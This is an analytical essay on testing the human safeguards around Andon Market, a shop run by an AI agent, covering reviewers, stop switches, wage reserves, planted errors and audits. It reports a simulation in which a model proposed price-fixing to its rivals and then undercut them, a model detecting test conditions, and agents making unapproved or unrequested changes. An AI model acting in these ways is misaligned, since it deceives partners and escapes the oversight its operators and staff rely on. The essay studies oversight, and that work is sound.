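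Some evidence supports giving reviewers protected time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people followed an AI's suggestion less closely when they had more time to decide. That time has to be free of other work. An operator could set aside one morning a week for staff cases and limit the number per morning, so that a long queue delays decisions instead of reducing the time spent on each.

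Freedom to disagree is harder to test, but the results support the same conclusion. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override the AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Reviewers should therefore be accountable for whether decisions were right, and never for speed or how often they overrule the agent. The form should also require written reasons for agreeing, because a tired reviewer will tend to agree if only a refusal requires an explanation.

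Nobody seems to have tested whether regular practice without the AI keeps managers good at staff decisions, but it is a reasonable guess from the doctors and the pilots. This practice is also easy to arrange, since the reviewer can handle one case in five from the raw records, with no recommendation. Comparing these cases with the rest can also help show whether the agent's advice is swaying the reviewer. If the reviewer upholds nine complaints in ten after seeing the advice and only six in ten without it, the advice is probably having an effect, though it takes dozens of cases to be sure.

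Wilson's team also tried the implicit association test, a timed exercise that measures unconscious associations, as a remedy. Participants who took it first were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status. The test takes only a few minutes, so it may be worth doing, but an effect of that size would not undo a strongly biased recommendation. Removing names from résumés before a person or an AI reads them addresses the cause more directly.

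### Staff and customers who believe the AI

Reviewers rely on an agent, but so do clerks, who follow its instructions all day, and customers, who believe what it tells them about the goods.

People can follow a machine further than they would predict. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit and ignored the door they had come in by. Half of them had just watched the robot get lost on the way to the room. The sample was small, and some participants may have guessed that the fire was not real, but the result suggests that staff who laugh at an agent's mistakes may still follow its orders in an emergency.

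The baristas in Stockholm have done well so far. They talked Mona out of cooking eggs in the high-speed oven, and Willison reports that they put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers can see. The shelf is funny and probably also useful, because it makes pointing out the manager's mistakes a normal part of the job.

The baristas caught the problem with the eggs because they know kitchens, but that knowledge doesn't help if Mona tells them that the electrician has checked a faulty socket or that Andon Labs has agreed to a refund. An agent can state either claim as confidently as it states the opening hours. Staff should confirm an instruction with a person if they can't check it themselves and a mistake could hurt someone or cost them money. That covers electrical faults, cleaning chemicals, allergies, anyone's private data and any request to pay with their own card.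 California law protects employees who refuse work that breaks safety rules and creates a real hazard, so the operator should put that right in writing.

Employees' questions about their own rights need the same care. A clerk may ask the AI manager whether a break is paid or how much sick leave is left. An agent that tends to be agreeable could invent an answer, and the clerk might never find out. These answers belong on a printed sheet with the name of someone to call.

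How the operator talks about the agent also matters. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Boston Consulting Group in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union presented AI as a teammate or employee. Staff were more likely to blame these AI "employees" for mistakes, and did their own jobs worse. If a clerk at Andon Market sees an error as Luna's problem, they have less reason to fix it. Calling Luna a program that Andon Labs runs would be more accurate.

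Operators can be liable for what their AI tells customers, at least in some places. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that he should have checked another page of its website. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

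A business can compensate a customer for a wrong fare, but a customer with a nut allergy needs the correct answer the first time. Andon Labs' vending agents gave customers false information partly because information had dropped out of the model's context window, and an ingredients list could be lost in the same way. The café's software should answer questions about allergens by showing a list that a person has checked, and the model should not rewrite it. If the list doesn't contain the answer, the customer should be told that nobody knows.

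### Whether people can stay in the loop

In its launch post, as quoted by blooloop, Andon Labs forecast that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" as it goes further, and that guarantees like its pledge will be "intractable". In its safety report eight months earlier, the company had planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and controls could withstand manipulation. By the launch post, it expected people to leave the loop because they couldn't keep up, whether or not they were still needed.

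Much of the pledge needs no reviewer for each case.

| Protection | What keeps it going |
|---|---|
| Wages on time and at the agreed rate | A contract, payroll software and a reserve |
| Rest days and quiet hours | Limits in the rota and messaging software |
| Telling applicants that the manager is an AI | Fixed wording in every advertisement |
| Approving leave when someone else can cover | A rule in the rota software |
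| Refusing leave or cutting hours | A person for each case |
| Choosing whom to hire | A person for each offer, and a sample of rejections |
| Warnings and dismissals | A person for each case, and another for appeals |

Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero makes a similar distinction. She told a Fortune conference that an agent can "go pretty far" if the outcome is deterministic, but that it is hard to take people out when a decision involves judgement (Oreskovic, 2026). A single policy can involve both. Software can record that a clerk arrived at 11:08, but deciding whether the lateness was "unexcused" takes judgement.

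The duty to pay wages is the clearest example of a guarantee that would still hold without human reviewers. Payroll software can pay a thousand clerks as easily as two. If the operator stops paying, the cause will be a lack of money or a decision not to pay, rather than the speed of the agent's thinking.

For the rest, the forecast depends on the number of cases and how long each takes. The estimate below is for one shop with three employees. It allows six hours for a dismissal, including an appeal, as in the procedure for dismissing staff. It allows four hours for a hiring round because Luna held about 20 interviews when it first hired, according to News Anyway, and a person should read the finalists' interviews and some of the others.

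| Type of case | Cases a year | Time per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring round | 2 | 4 hours | 8 |
| Warning or dismissal | 2 | 6 hours | 12 |
| Refused leave or cut in hours | 24 | 20 minutes | 8 |
| Dispute about pay | 12 | 15 minutes | 3 |
| Total | | | 31 |

A full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year after holidays. If half of that is protected time for cases, one reviewer has 800 hours and can cover 25 shops. Andon Labs' shop and café together would need around 62 hours a year, or a little over an hour a week, which a company of eight or ten people can manage.

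But the same reviewer could not check every decision at even one shop. Luna claims in *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day. At 40 a day and four minutes each, reviewing them would take about 970 hours a year. Andon Labs' forecast has already come true if "in the loop" means approving every decision, but it is a long way off if the phrase means deciding who keeps a job.

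Faster agents would widen this gap, because the number of staff cases grows with the number of staff. A faster agent could place a thousand orders in the time it now takes to place ten, but a shop with three employees could still dismiss at most three people. Andon Labs would not have to review every case itself, since a customer who brings a business onto its Pion platform is also an operator and can supply a reviewer.

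The estimate could be badly wrong. If there were twice as many cases and each took three times as long, a shop would need 186 hours a year and one reviewer could cover only four shops. Cases can also arrive all at once. A new model that is stricter about lateness might recommend a dismissal in all 25 shops in the same week, which would take 150 hours to review, or about ten weeks of the reviewer's case time. The delay does little harm to staff if nothing takes effect until the review is over, because they keep working and getting paid while the operator bears the cost.

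The forecast looks strongest for gig work. Suppose an agent books 200 people a week for one-off errands. Spending five minutes reviewing each choice would take about 870 hours a year for a single business, which exceeds one reviewer's protected time. The operator would do better to remove judgement from the choice, for instance by setting one price and giving each job to the first qualified person who accepts. The reviewer could then concentrate on unpaid jobs and bans, because those harm workers most.

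"Intractable" could also mean that people won't be able to understand the agent's reasons. An agent that runs a thousand shops might find that moving one clerk to shorter shifts raises profits, based on patterns no person could follow. The reviewer can still ask for a reason that they can check and the clerk can answer, and refuse the change if there isn't one. This would sometimes mean rejecting a profitable decision, so the guarantee would cost the business more, but the business could still keep it.

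### Competition against law and liability

Operators are more likely to drop human review because of its cost. At the $100 an hour assumed for the dismissal procedure, 31 hours a year cost $3,100, about 2 per cent of the wages of three full-time clerks on $24 an hour. On the pessimistic estimate, the cost is $18,600, or 12 per cent. A shop could absorb 2 per cent, but 12 per cent would give a rival without reviewers a real advantage.

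Many companies seem to want to go that way. Goryachev cites a Gartner survey of 469 executives, 27 per cent of whom expected their companies to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. Their answers don't commit them to anything, and they may have been thinking of invoices rather than dismissals. But Fortune reports that Petersson describes his goal as zero human "decision-makers", so at least one operator plans to remove reviewers even where the calculation shows it could afford them.

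A law that requires human review takes away most of the advantage of skipping it, because rivals have to pay for it as well. The EU's rules on platform work and California's new law on dismissals by AI both move towards such a requirement. Their weakness, which Green identified, is that a quick signature may satisfy them. In that case, the cheapest lawful option is a reviewer who always agrees, and competition will lead many businesses to choose it. The law therefore has to require evidence of what the reviewer did.

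Liability gives employers more reason to prevent some mistakes than others. If we assume that defending one discrimination claim costs $75,000, a review costing $3,100 a year pays for itself by preventing one claim every 24 years. But most employers in California can lawfully dismiss someone for a bad reason or none. A clerk who loses a job because an AI agent misread the rota may have no claim, so without a contract or a stricter law, the employer has little financial reason to prevent that mistake.

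Insurance could weaken or strengthen an employer's incentive to review AI decisions properly. Many American employers are insured against claims by staff, and they have less reason to be careful when the insurer pays. An insurer can correct for this by charging more to businesses without a proper review, or by refusing to cover decisions made by AI. Insurers have started looking for ways to avoid covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Those policies mostly concern injuries to customers and damage to property, so they do little for a dismissed clerk, but similar exclusions in employment cover would make operators pay for their agents' mistakes themselves.

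An operator that means to keep the pledge as it grows could publish how many hours of review each business needs and open another business only when someone has those hours free. Andon Labs could do this now, while it has one shop and one café and keeping the pledge would take little more than an hour a week.

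## Testing whether the safeguards work

A reviewer may have an hour a week set aside for staff cases, but the operator still needs to know whether the reviews catch problems, whether the off switch works and whether staff will be paid without the agent. The operator can't find this out by testing the agent.

A safeguard test measures whether anyone gets hurt once the agent has made a mistake or stopped working. Unlike a test of how often the agent makes mistakes, it doesn't depend on how good the agent is. To test the wage reserve, for example, the operator switches the agent off, empties its account and checks whether staff are still paid on payday.

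Commentary on Andon Market mostly concerns the agent, Luna. The Next Web lists three things that would settle the debate about it: whether Luna ever acts without being asked, whether the shop makes a profit, and who is liable once no company backs the agent. Passing or failing the first two would not show whether clerks get paid on time, including during an outage.

### Why a profit score says little about staff

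In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' best-known test, a language model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can stay organised over a long period. But the simulated business has no employees, so a model cannot lose points for cancelling their shifts or paying them late. It also has no person on call, so the score doesn't show whether anyone could stop the model.

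In a business with staff, the same score would often reward harming them. The final balance goes up if the AI sends a clerk home unpaid on a quiet afternoon, and goes down if it pays wages through a two-day outage or hires an outside adviser to hear appeals.

A simulation from July 2026 shows that a profitable move can also be unethical. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending businesses, and all three paid $1.50 for a bottle of drink. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to take its rivals' customers. A test that judged Sol only by its bank balance would count this as good management. In the United States, an agreement between competing shops to fix prices is a crime.

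The transcript of such a run is therefore more useful to an operator than the score. Anyone thinking of putting Sol in charge of a shop would want to know that it broke an agreement as soon as breaking it was profitable, since managers also make agreements with staff.

### What Andon Labs' replays found

A replay test gives a recorded situation to the same model or others to see what each would decide. After Luna recommended dismissing an employee for repeated lateness, Andon Labs replayed the case three times on each of seven models. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal every time, and that the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. TechFeed gives no figures for the other two models, but between 12 and 16 of the 21 runs must have produced a recommendation to dismiss.

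A user on X then predicted that GPT-4o, a much older model, would have kept the employee. Andon Labs tested the model, and it chose to fire the employee in 20 per cent of runs, which means there were at least five runs.

The company said in its announcement, reproduced by NDTV, that "most models would have done the same". Four out of seven is a majority, but three runs per model is very few. In three runs, a model that recommends dismissal 37 per cent of the time has a one-in-20 chance of recommending it every time, and one that recommends it 63 per cent of the time has the same chance of never doing so. Terra and the four strict models may therefore differ less than they appear to.

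The meaning of the result also depends on the prompt, which the press accounts do not include. If the replays included the leading question that Andon Labs put to Luna, they measured how models respond to a boss who seems to want a dismissal. TechFeed notes that GPT-4o had a reputation for excessive agreement with its users, but this could explain its leniency only if the replays left the leading question out. With the question included, agreeing would have meant recommending dismissal.

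A more informative replay would use four versions of the same file:

1. The clock-in records and messages alone.
2. The same records with the attendance policy.
3. The policy and records, plus dated evidence of earlier warnings.
4. All of that, plus the leading question.

Comparing the third and fourth versions would show how much the question itself matters. About 40 runs of each would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

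Even a good replay leaves out most of what went wrong at Andon Market. Luna's main failure was forgetting its own policy, but a replay gives the model the relevant facts when it makes the decision. The employee in a replay also can't respond to what the model writes by explaining, improving or resigning.

The hiring replay was easier to interpret. In all 21 runs, the models recommended hiring the candidate for the vacant post, despite the warning signs. After Andon Labs reminded them of how the previous employee had behaved, they asked to check references first in 18 of 21 runs. In the next stage, the candidate had worked a paid trial shift but no referee had answered, and the models still recommended hiring in 17 of 21 runs. If the same runs went through both stages, then in at least 14 of them the models asked to check references and later recommended hiring without hearing from a referee.

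A reminder to be careful wears off within one decision, so operators have one more reason to have software block any job offer without a reference. Asking a second model would not have helped at first, because none of the seven objected. But the 21 runs all concerned one candidate, so they are weak evidence of how the models would treat another. Andon Labs also does not seem to have shown the file to human shop managers, some of whom would probably have hired the candidate too.

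The company also tested trade-offs between staff and the business. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, sided with employees 63 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. The newsletter appears to be AI-written and omits the prompts, number of runs and scoring rules. Both percentages could come from as few as 19 answers per model, which would give each a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. If every answer had to favour one side, Sol sided with employees only 26 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two models is probably real even with so few answers.

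"Siding with employees" is hard to interpret without the scoring rules. Because the employee wanted to save for a car, a simple rule would count Luna's approval of a month without a day off as siding with them. Luna's later note, quoted by LobsterBlog, was more critical: "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." A useful test would score each answer on definite outcomes, such as whether the employee kept their rest day and pay.

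These replays tested only models, although people made the final decision about the dismissal. An operator could test human reviewers too, by sending the same file to several outside reviewers and including the leading question in only half of the copies. If the reviewers who see the question choose dismissal far more often, that suggests leading questions can sway the human review meant to act as a safeguard.

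### A test for each safeguard

The pass marks below are suggestions for a small shop. No regulator seems to have set any for AI-run businesses.

| Safeguard | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping payments | Raise a false emergency alert at a random hour, without warning | Minutes until a small test payment fails | 8 minutes, and nothing leaves the bank or outbox in the next hour |
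| Manual operation | Leave the agent off for a whole day | Hours in which staff can make sales | Every opening hour, with no sale lost for lack of permission |
| Wages | Switch the agent off and empty its account before a payday | Wages that arrive in full and on the due date | All of them |
| Review of staff cases | Plant known errors among real cases | Share of errors that the reviewer identifies in writing | No misses in 59, or one in 93 |
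| Changes by the reviewer | Compare the agent's first recommendation with the final decision | Share changed, and in which direction | None, for the reasons below |
| Reaching a person | Staff phone the posted number at 20 random times | Minutes until a person answers | 5 minutes on every call |
| Appeals | Run a mock appeal against a plainly wrong decision | Who decides, what they read first, and the result | Someone uninvolved reads the original records and reverses the decision |

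The eight-minute limit for stopping payments allows five minutes for the person on call to answer and three to cut the agent off. Timing has to start at the alert, because a switch that works in seconds does little good if nobody answers the alert.

The wage test should use a real payday, since a one-dollar trial payment would not show whether the account holds enough for the full amount. Someone must be ready to pay staff by hand the same day if the payroll fails, so that the test never makes a clerk late with rent.

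Safeguards enforced by ordinary software need few tests. If the card issuer blocks a forbidden payment once, it will almost certainly block the next one, unless somebody changes the settings. People and language models vary from one case to the next, so a single success is much weaker evidence that they will succeed again.

The share of recommendations that a reviewer changes can't have a pass mark. Suppose three reviewers each handle 100 recommendations and change ten.

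| Reviewer | Mistakes by the agent | Mistakes corrected | Good recommendations spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Overwhelmed | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Guessing at random | 10 | 1 | 9 |

All three have changed 10 per cent, so all three would meet a 10 per cent target. A target would also encourage reviewers to overrule the agent near the end of the month just to meet it.

In the dismissal at Andon Market, people accepted Luna's last recommendation, so a simple count would record no change. But Luna had first recommended a verbal warning, and people moved the outcome to dismissal. The software should therefore save the agent's first answer before anyone comments on it, and the operator should count changes that help the employee separately from changes that hurt them.

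### How many planted errors are enough

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an operator plants to test a reviewer. Airport security tests its screeners the same way, with X-ray machines that insert pictures of fake weapons among the scans of real bags.

Someone other than the reviewer makes a seeded error by changing one fact in a closed case. They might move a clock-in time, record a colleague's late arrival against the wrong person, or remove the message in which the agent excused the lateness. The altered case then joins the reviewer's queue. The software must stop the decision from taking effect and keep it out of anyone's personnel file. The reviewer has to name the fault to score a catch, so someone who rejects cases at random can't pass.

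A perfect score on 30 seeded errors doesn't prove that a reviewer never misses one. The rule of thumb for approval gates would put the highest plausible miss rate at three in 30, and the exact figure is only a little lower. A reviewer with a true miss rate of *m* catches *n* errors in a row with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

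*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 errors, this gives about 9.5 per cent. To get below 5 per cent, the operator needs a test with at least 59 errors, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is under 0.05.

| Errors planted, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A reviewer who misses only one error in 50 has about a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59 planted errors, so requiring a perfect score would fail many good reviewers. An operator that wants to allow one miss can decide at the start to plant 93 errors instead. One miss in 93 still keeps the highest plausible miss rate just under 5 per cent.

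The planted errors should be ones that a careful reader of the original records would find. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when they saw a wrong suggestion. If the planted errors are that subtle, even good reviewers will miss many of them, and the operator will learn only that the cases are hard.

A single shop would take too long to reach 59 planted cases. The previous section estimated that a shop with three employees has about 40 staff cases a year. If one in ten is planted, that makes about four a year, and reaching 59 would take nearly 15 years. Planting more would speed up the test, but reviewers would then do better in it than at work, because people find rare things harder to spot. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching pictures for a target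 missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Small tests can still identify very poor reviewers. A reviewer who approves everything will miss the first error, and one who misses half of all errors has only a 3 per cent chance of catching five in a row. A shop can therefore find out within about a year whether its review is a formality, even if it can't prove that the review is excellent.

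Pooling results across shops solves much of the problem. A reviewer who covers 25 shops would see about 1,000 cases a year and, with 100 planted errors a year, would reach 59 planted errors in about seven months. Pooling also makes the errors harder to recognise as planted. A reviewer who knows all three clerks in one shop would notice an invented fourth, but would probably not remember the names of all 75 clerks across 25 such shops.

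Results should be reported separately for each reviewer and each kind of decision. If two reviewers are each tested on 30 errors, and one misses three while the other misses none, the pooled miss rate is 5 per cent, but the first reviewer's own rate is 10 per cent. Good results on leave requests also don't prove that someone reviews dismissals well, and there are far fewer dismissals to test with. Andon Labs could help by collecting results from businesses on its Pion platform, most of which will be too small to do much testing alone.

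### Who should do the testing

The operator should run most of the tests because it has the passwords, the payroll and the shop, and it can repeat a drill the week after a failure. But it also chooses when to test, how hard to make the test and whether to publish the result.

Airport security shows the risk of relying on in-house tests. It was already testing screeners by putting fake weapons on their screens when undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past them in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in 2015. An AI-run business therefore needs someone from outside to choose the dates of some drills, write some of the seeded errors and keep the answers.

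An outside auditor would also need the full records. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a reader asked Luna for logs separating human decisions from its own. In reply, the post describes a typical week and gives a few examples. An auditor should receive the full log and check a sample against bank statements and messages. Two days of auditing a year, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $1,600.

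A duty to hire an auditor may achieve little if nobody enforces it. New York City requires independent audits of some automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit report, though some of the others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The audits compare how a tool treats different groups, but they don't test the people who are supposed to correct it.

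Labour inspectors can demand records and order changes, which an auditor working for the company can't do. They are well placed to check wages, breaks and working hours, and the labour inspection that Petersson says the Stockholm café passed was useful for that. But inspectors don't usually test the safeguards by switching off the AI manager or by planting false evidence in a dismissal file to see whether anyone notices.

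Workers and their representatives can check things that nobody else sees, such as whether the person on call answers and whether a clerk who complained got fewer shifts the next month. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. An operator could adopt the same rule for a shop and let staff choose which safeguard to test next. In a shop with three employees and no union, it would be easy to guess who gave which answer in an anonymous survey, so an outside adviser should collect the answers.

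Incident databases are the weakest of these checks. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) classifies the case as an incident because of "significant financial harm to the store". That reasoning leaves out the employee's lost job. An earlier entry, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), is closer to staff concerns because it lists false statements and surveillance.

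People can use such a database to find cases, but not to measure how often safeguards fail. A stop switch that works produces no news story and no entry. A company that invites reporters in will also have more entries than one that fires people quietly.

### Publicity, test conditions and changing models

Andon Labs' unusual frankness about its agents is weak evidence that its safeguards work. The Star quotes its admission that the dismissal was "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Moneywise reports that Petersson told NBC News the company wants to be very transparent about the shortcomings "of the models". But the models come from other companies, and a failure by Luna makes an interesting research result. A failed wage test or an unanswered emergency call would be Andon Labs' own failure, and the company has published no measurements of either.

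According to Moneywise, the company works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so when it reports that one model is harsher than another, it is often comparing its customers' products. Publishing the prompts and the individual answers would let outsiders check the comparison.

Publicity affects the shop as well as the reports about it. Barmann suspects that the shop exists mainly for marketing, and a company that wants good press has a strong reason to pay its clerks on time, especially when reporters keep interviewing them. The clerks have complained about the AI manager's memory and the strangeness of the job, but none seems to have mentioned late wages. This is mildly reassuring about Andon Market, though a shop that no reporter visits would not be under the same pressure.

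Staff who know they are part of an experiment may behave differently too. A clerk at Andon Market knows that researchers find Luna's mistakes interesting, so phoning an engineer about one is easy. In an ordinary chain, the same call might feel like complaining about the boss. Reviewers will be more careful in a week when they expect planted errors, so an operator should plant a few all year round. Models can also notice test conditions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought someone was testing it, so a replay with an obviously artificial prompt may not predict what the model would do in a shop.

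Test results for an agent may no longer hold when its model changes, and a newer model may do worse. Toloka, a company that sells AI testing, gave models 711 fixed office tasks and checked whether the final database was exactly right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about four points below the older GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored seven to nine points below it, although both beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents. In the workflows where GPT-5.5 had been reliable and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were extra actions or wrong values written to the database. A shop's agent with this tendency might complete the rota correctly and then cancel a shift without being asked.

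SaaStr reports that the payroll company Rippling found something similar when it scored 2,100 runs per model on payroll data. Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate than two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Seven models scored between 88.5 and 89.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance, and the best model scored only 91 per cent. These are companies' own tests, and the tasks may not resemble those of a gift shop. But if the best model gets nine payroll tasks in a hundred wrong, that is a good reason not to let the agent handle wages.

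Luna ran on at least three models in its first five months, so the operator would have had to repeat its agent tests every couple of months. Tests of the safeguards stay valid longer because a new model doesn't change the bank's spending limit, the clerk's key or the number behind the counter. But it may change the kinds of mistakes that reach the reviewer, so whoever writes the seeded errors should base them on mistakes from the new model's first few weeks of work.

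### A scorecard for Andon Market

The public evidence up to September 2026 includes one clear failure, from the June outage, and no documented pass. Andon Labs may have run some of these tests privately. It could fill in the rows on payments and manual operation after a single drill, and the row on wages after the next payday.

| Safeguard | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gates | *On Running a Real Business* lists stock orders and schedule changes that no person approved first | None for those decisions; not known for others |
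| Monitoring | News Anyway describes an automatic checker that alerts the company; months of lateness went without a warning from Luna | Late action in one case; share of problems caught not known |
| Time to stop payments | Staff can intervene through Slack, according to News Anyway; nobody has published a timed test | Not known |
| Manual operation | The Next Web reports that a clerk had no authority to take payment while Luna was offline | Failed in June; not known since |
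| Wages with the agent off and its account empty | Andon Labs is the legal employer, and people sort out pay after Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life | Sensible arrangement; test result not known |
| Seeded errors caught | No published test | Not known |
| Recommendations changed | People reversed the plan for a month without a day off, stopped one hire, and moved one case from a warning to dismissal | Some changed; share not known |
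| Staff able to reach a person | News Anyway names Leah Stamm as Luna's main human contact, and one worker phones the engineers | Possible at least sometimes; response times not known |
| Human decision on dismissal | People reviewed and carried out the dismissal, after a colleague had asked Luna a leading question | Partly met |
| Appeals decided independently | No published procedure or appeal | Not known |
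| Independent audit | No published audit of the shop | Not known |
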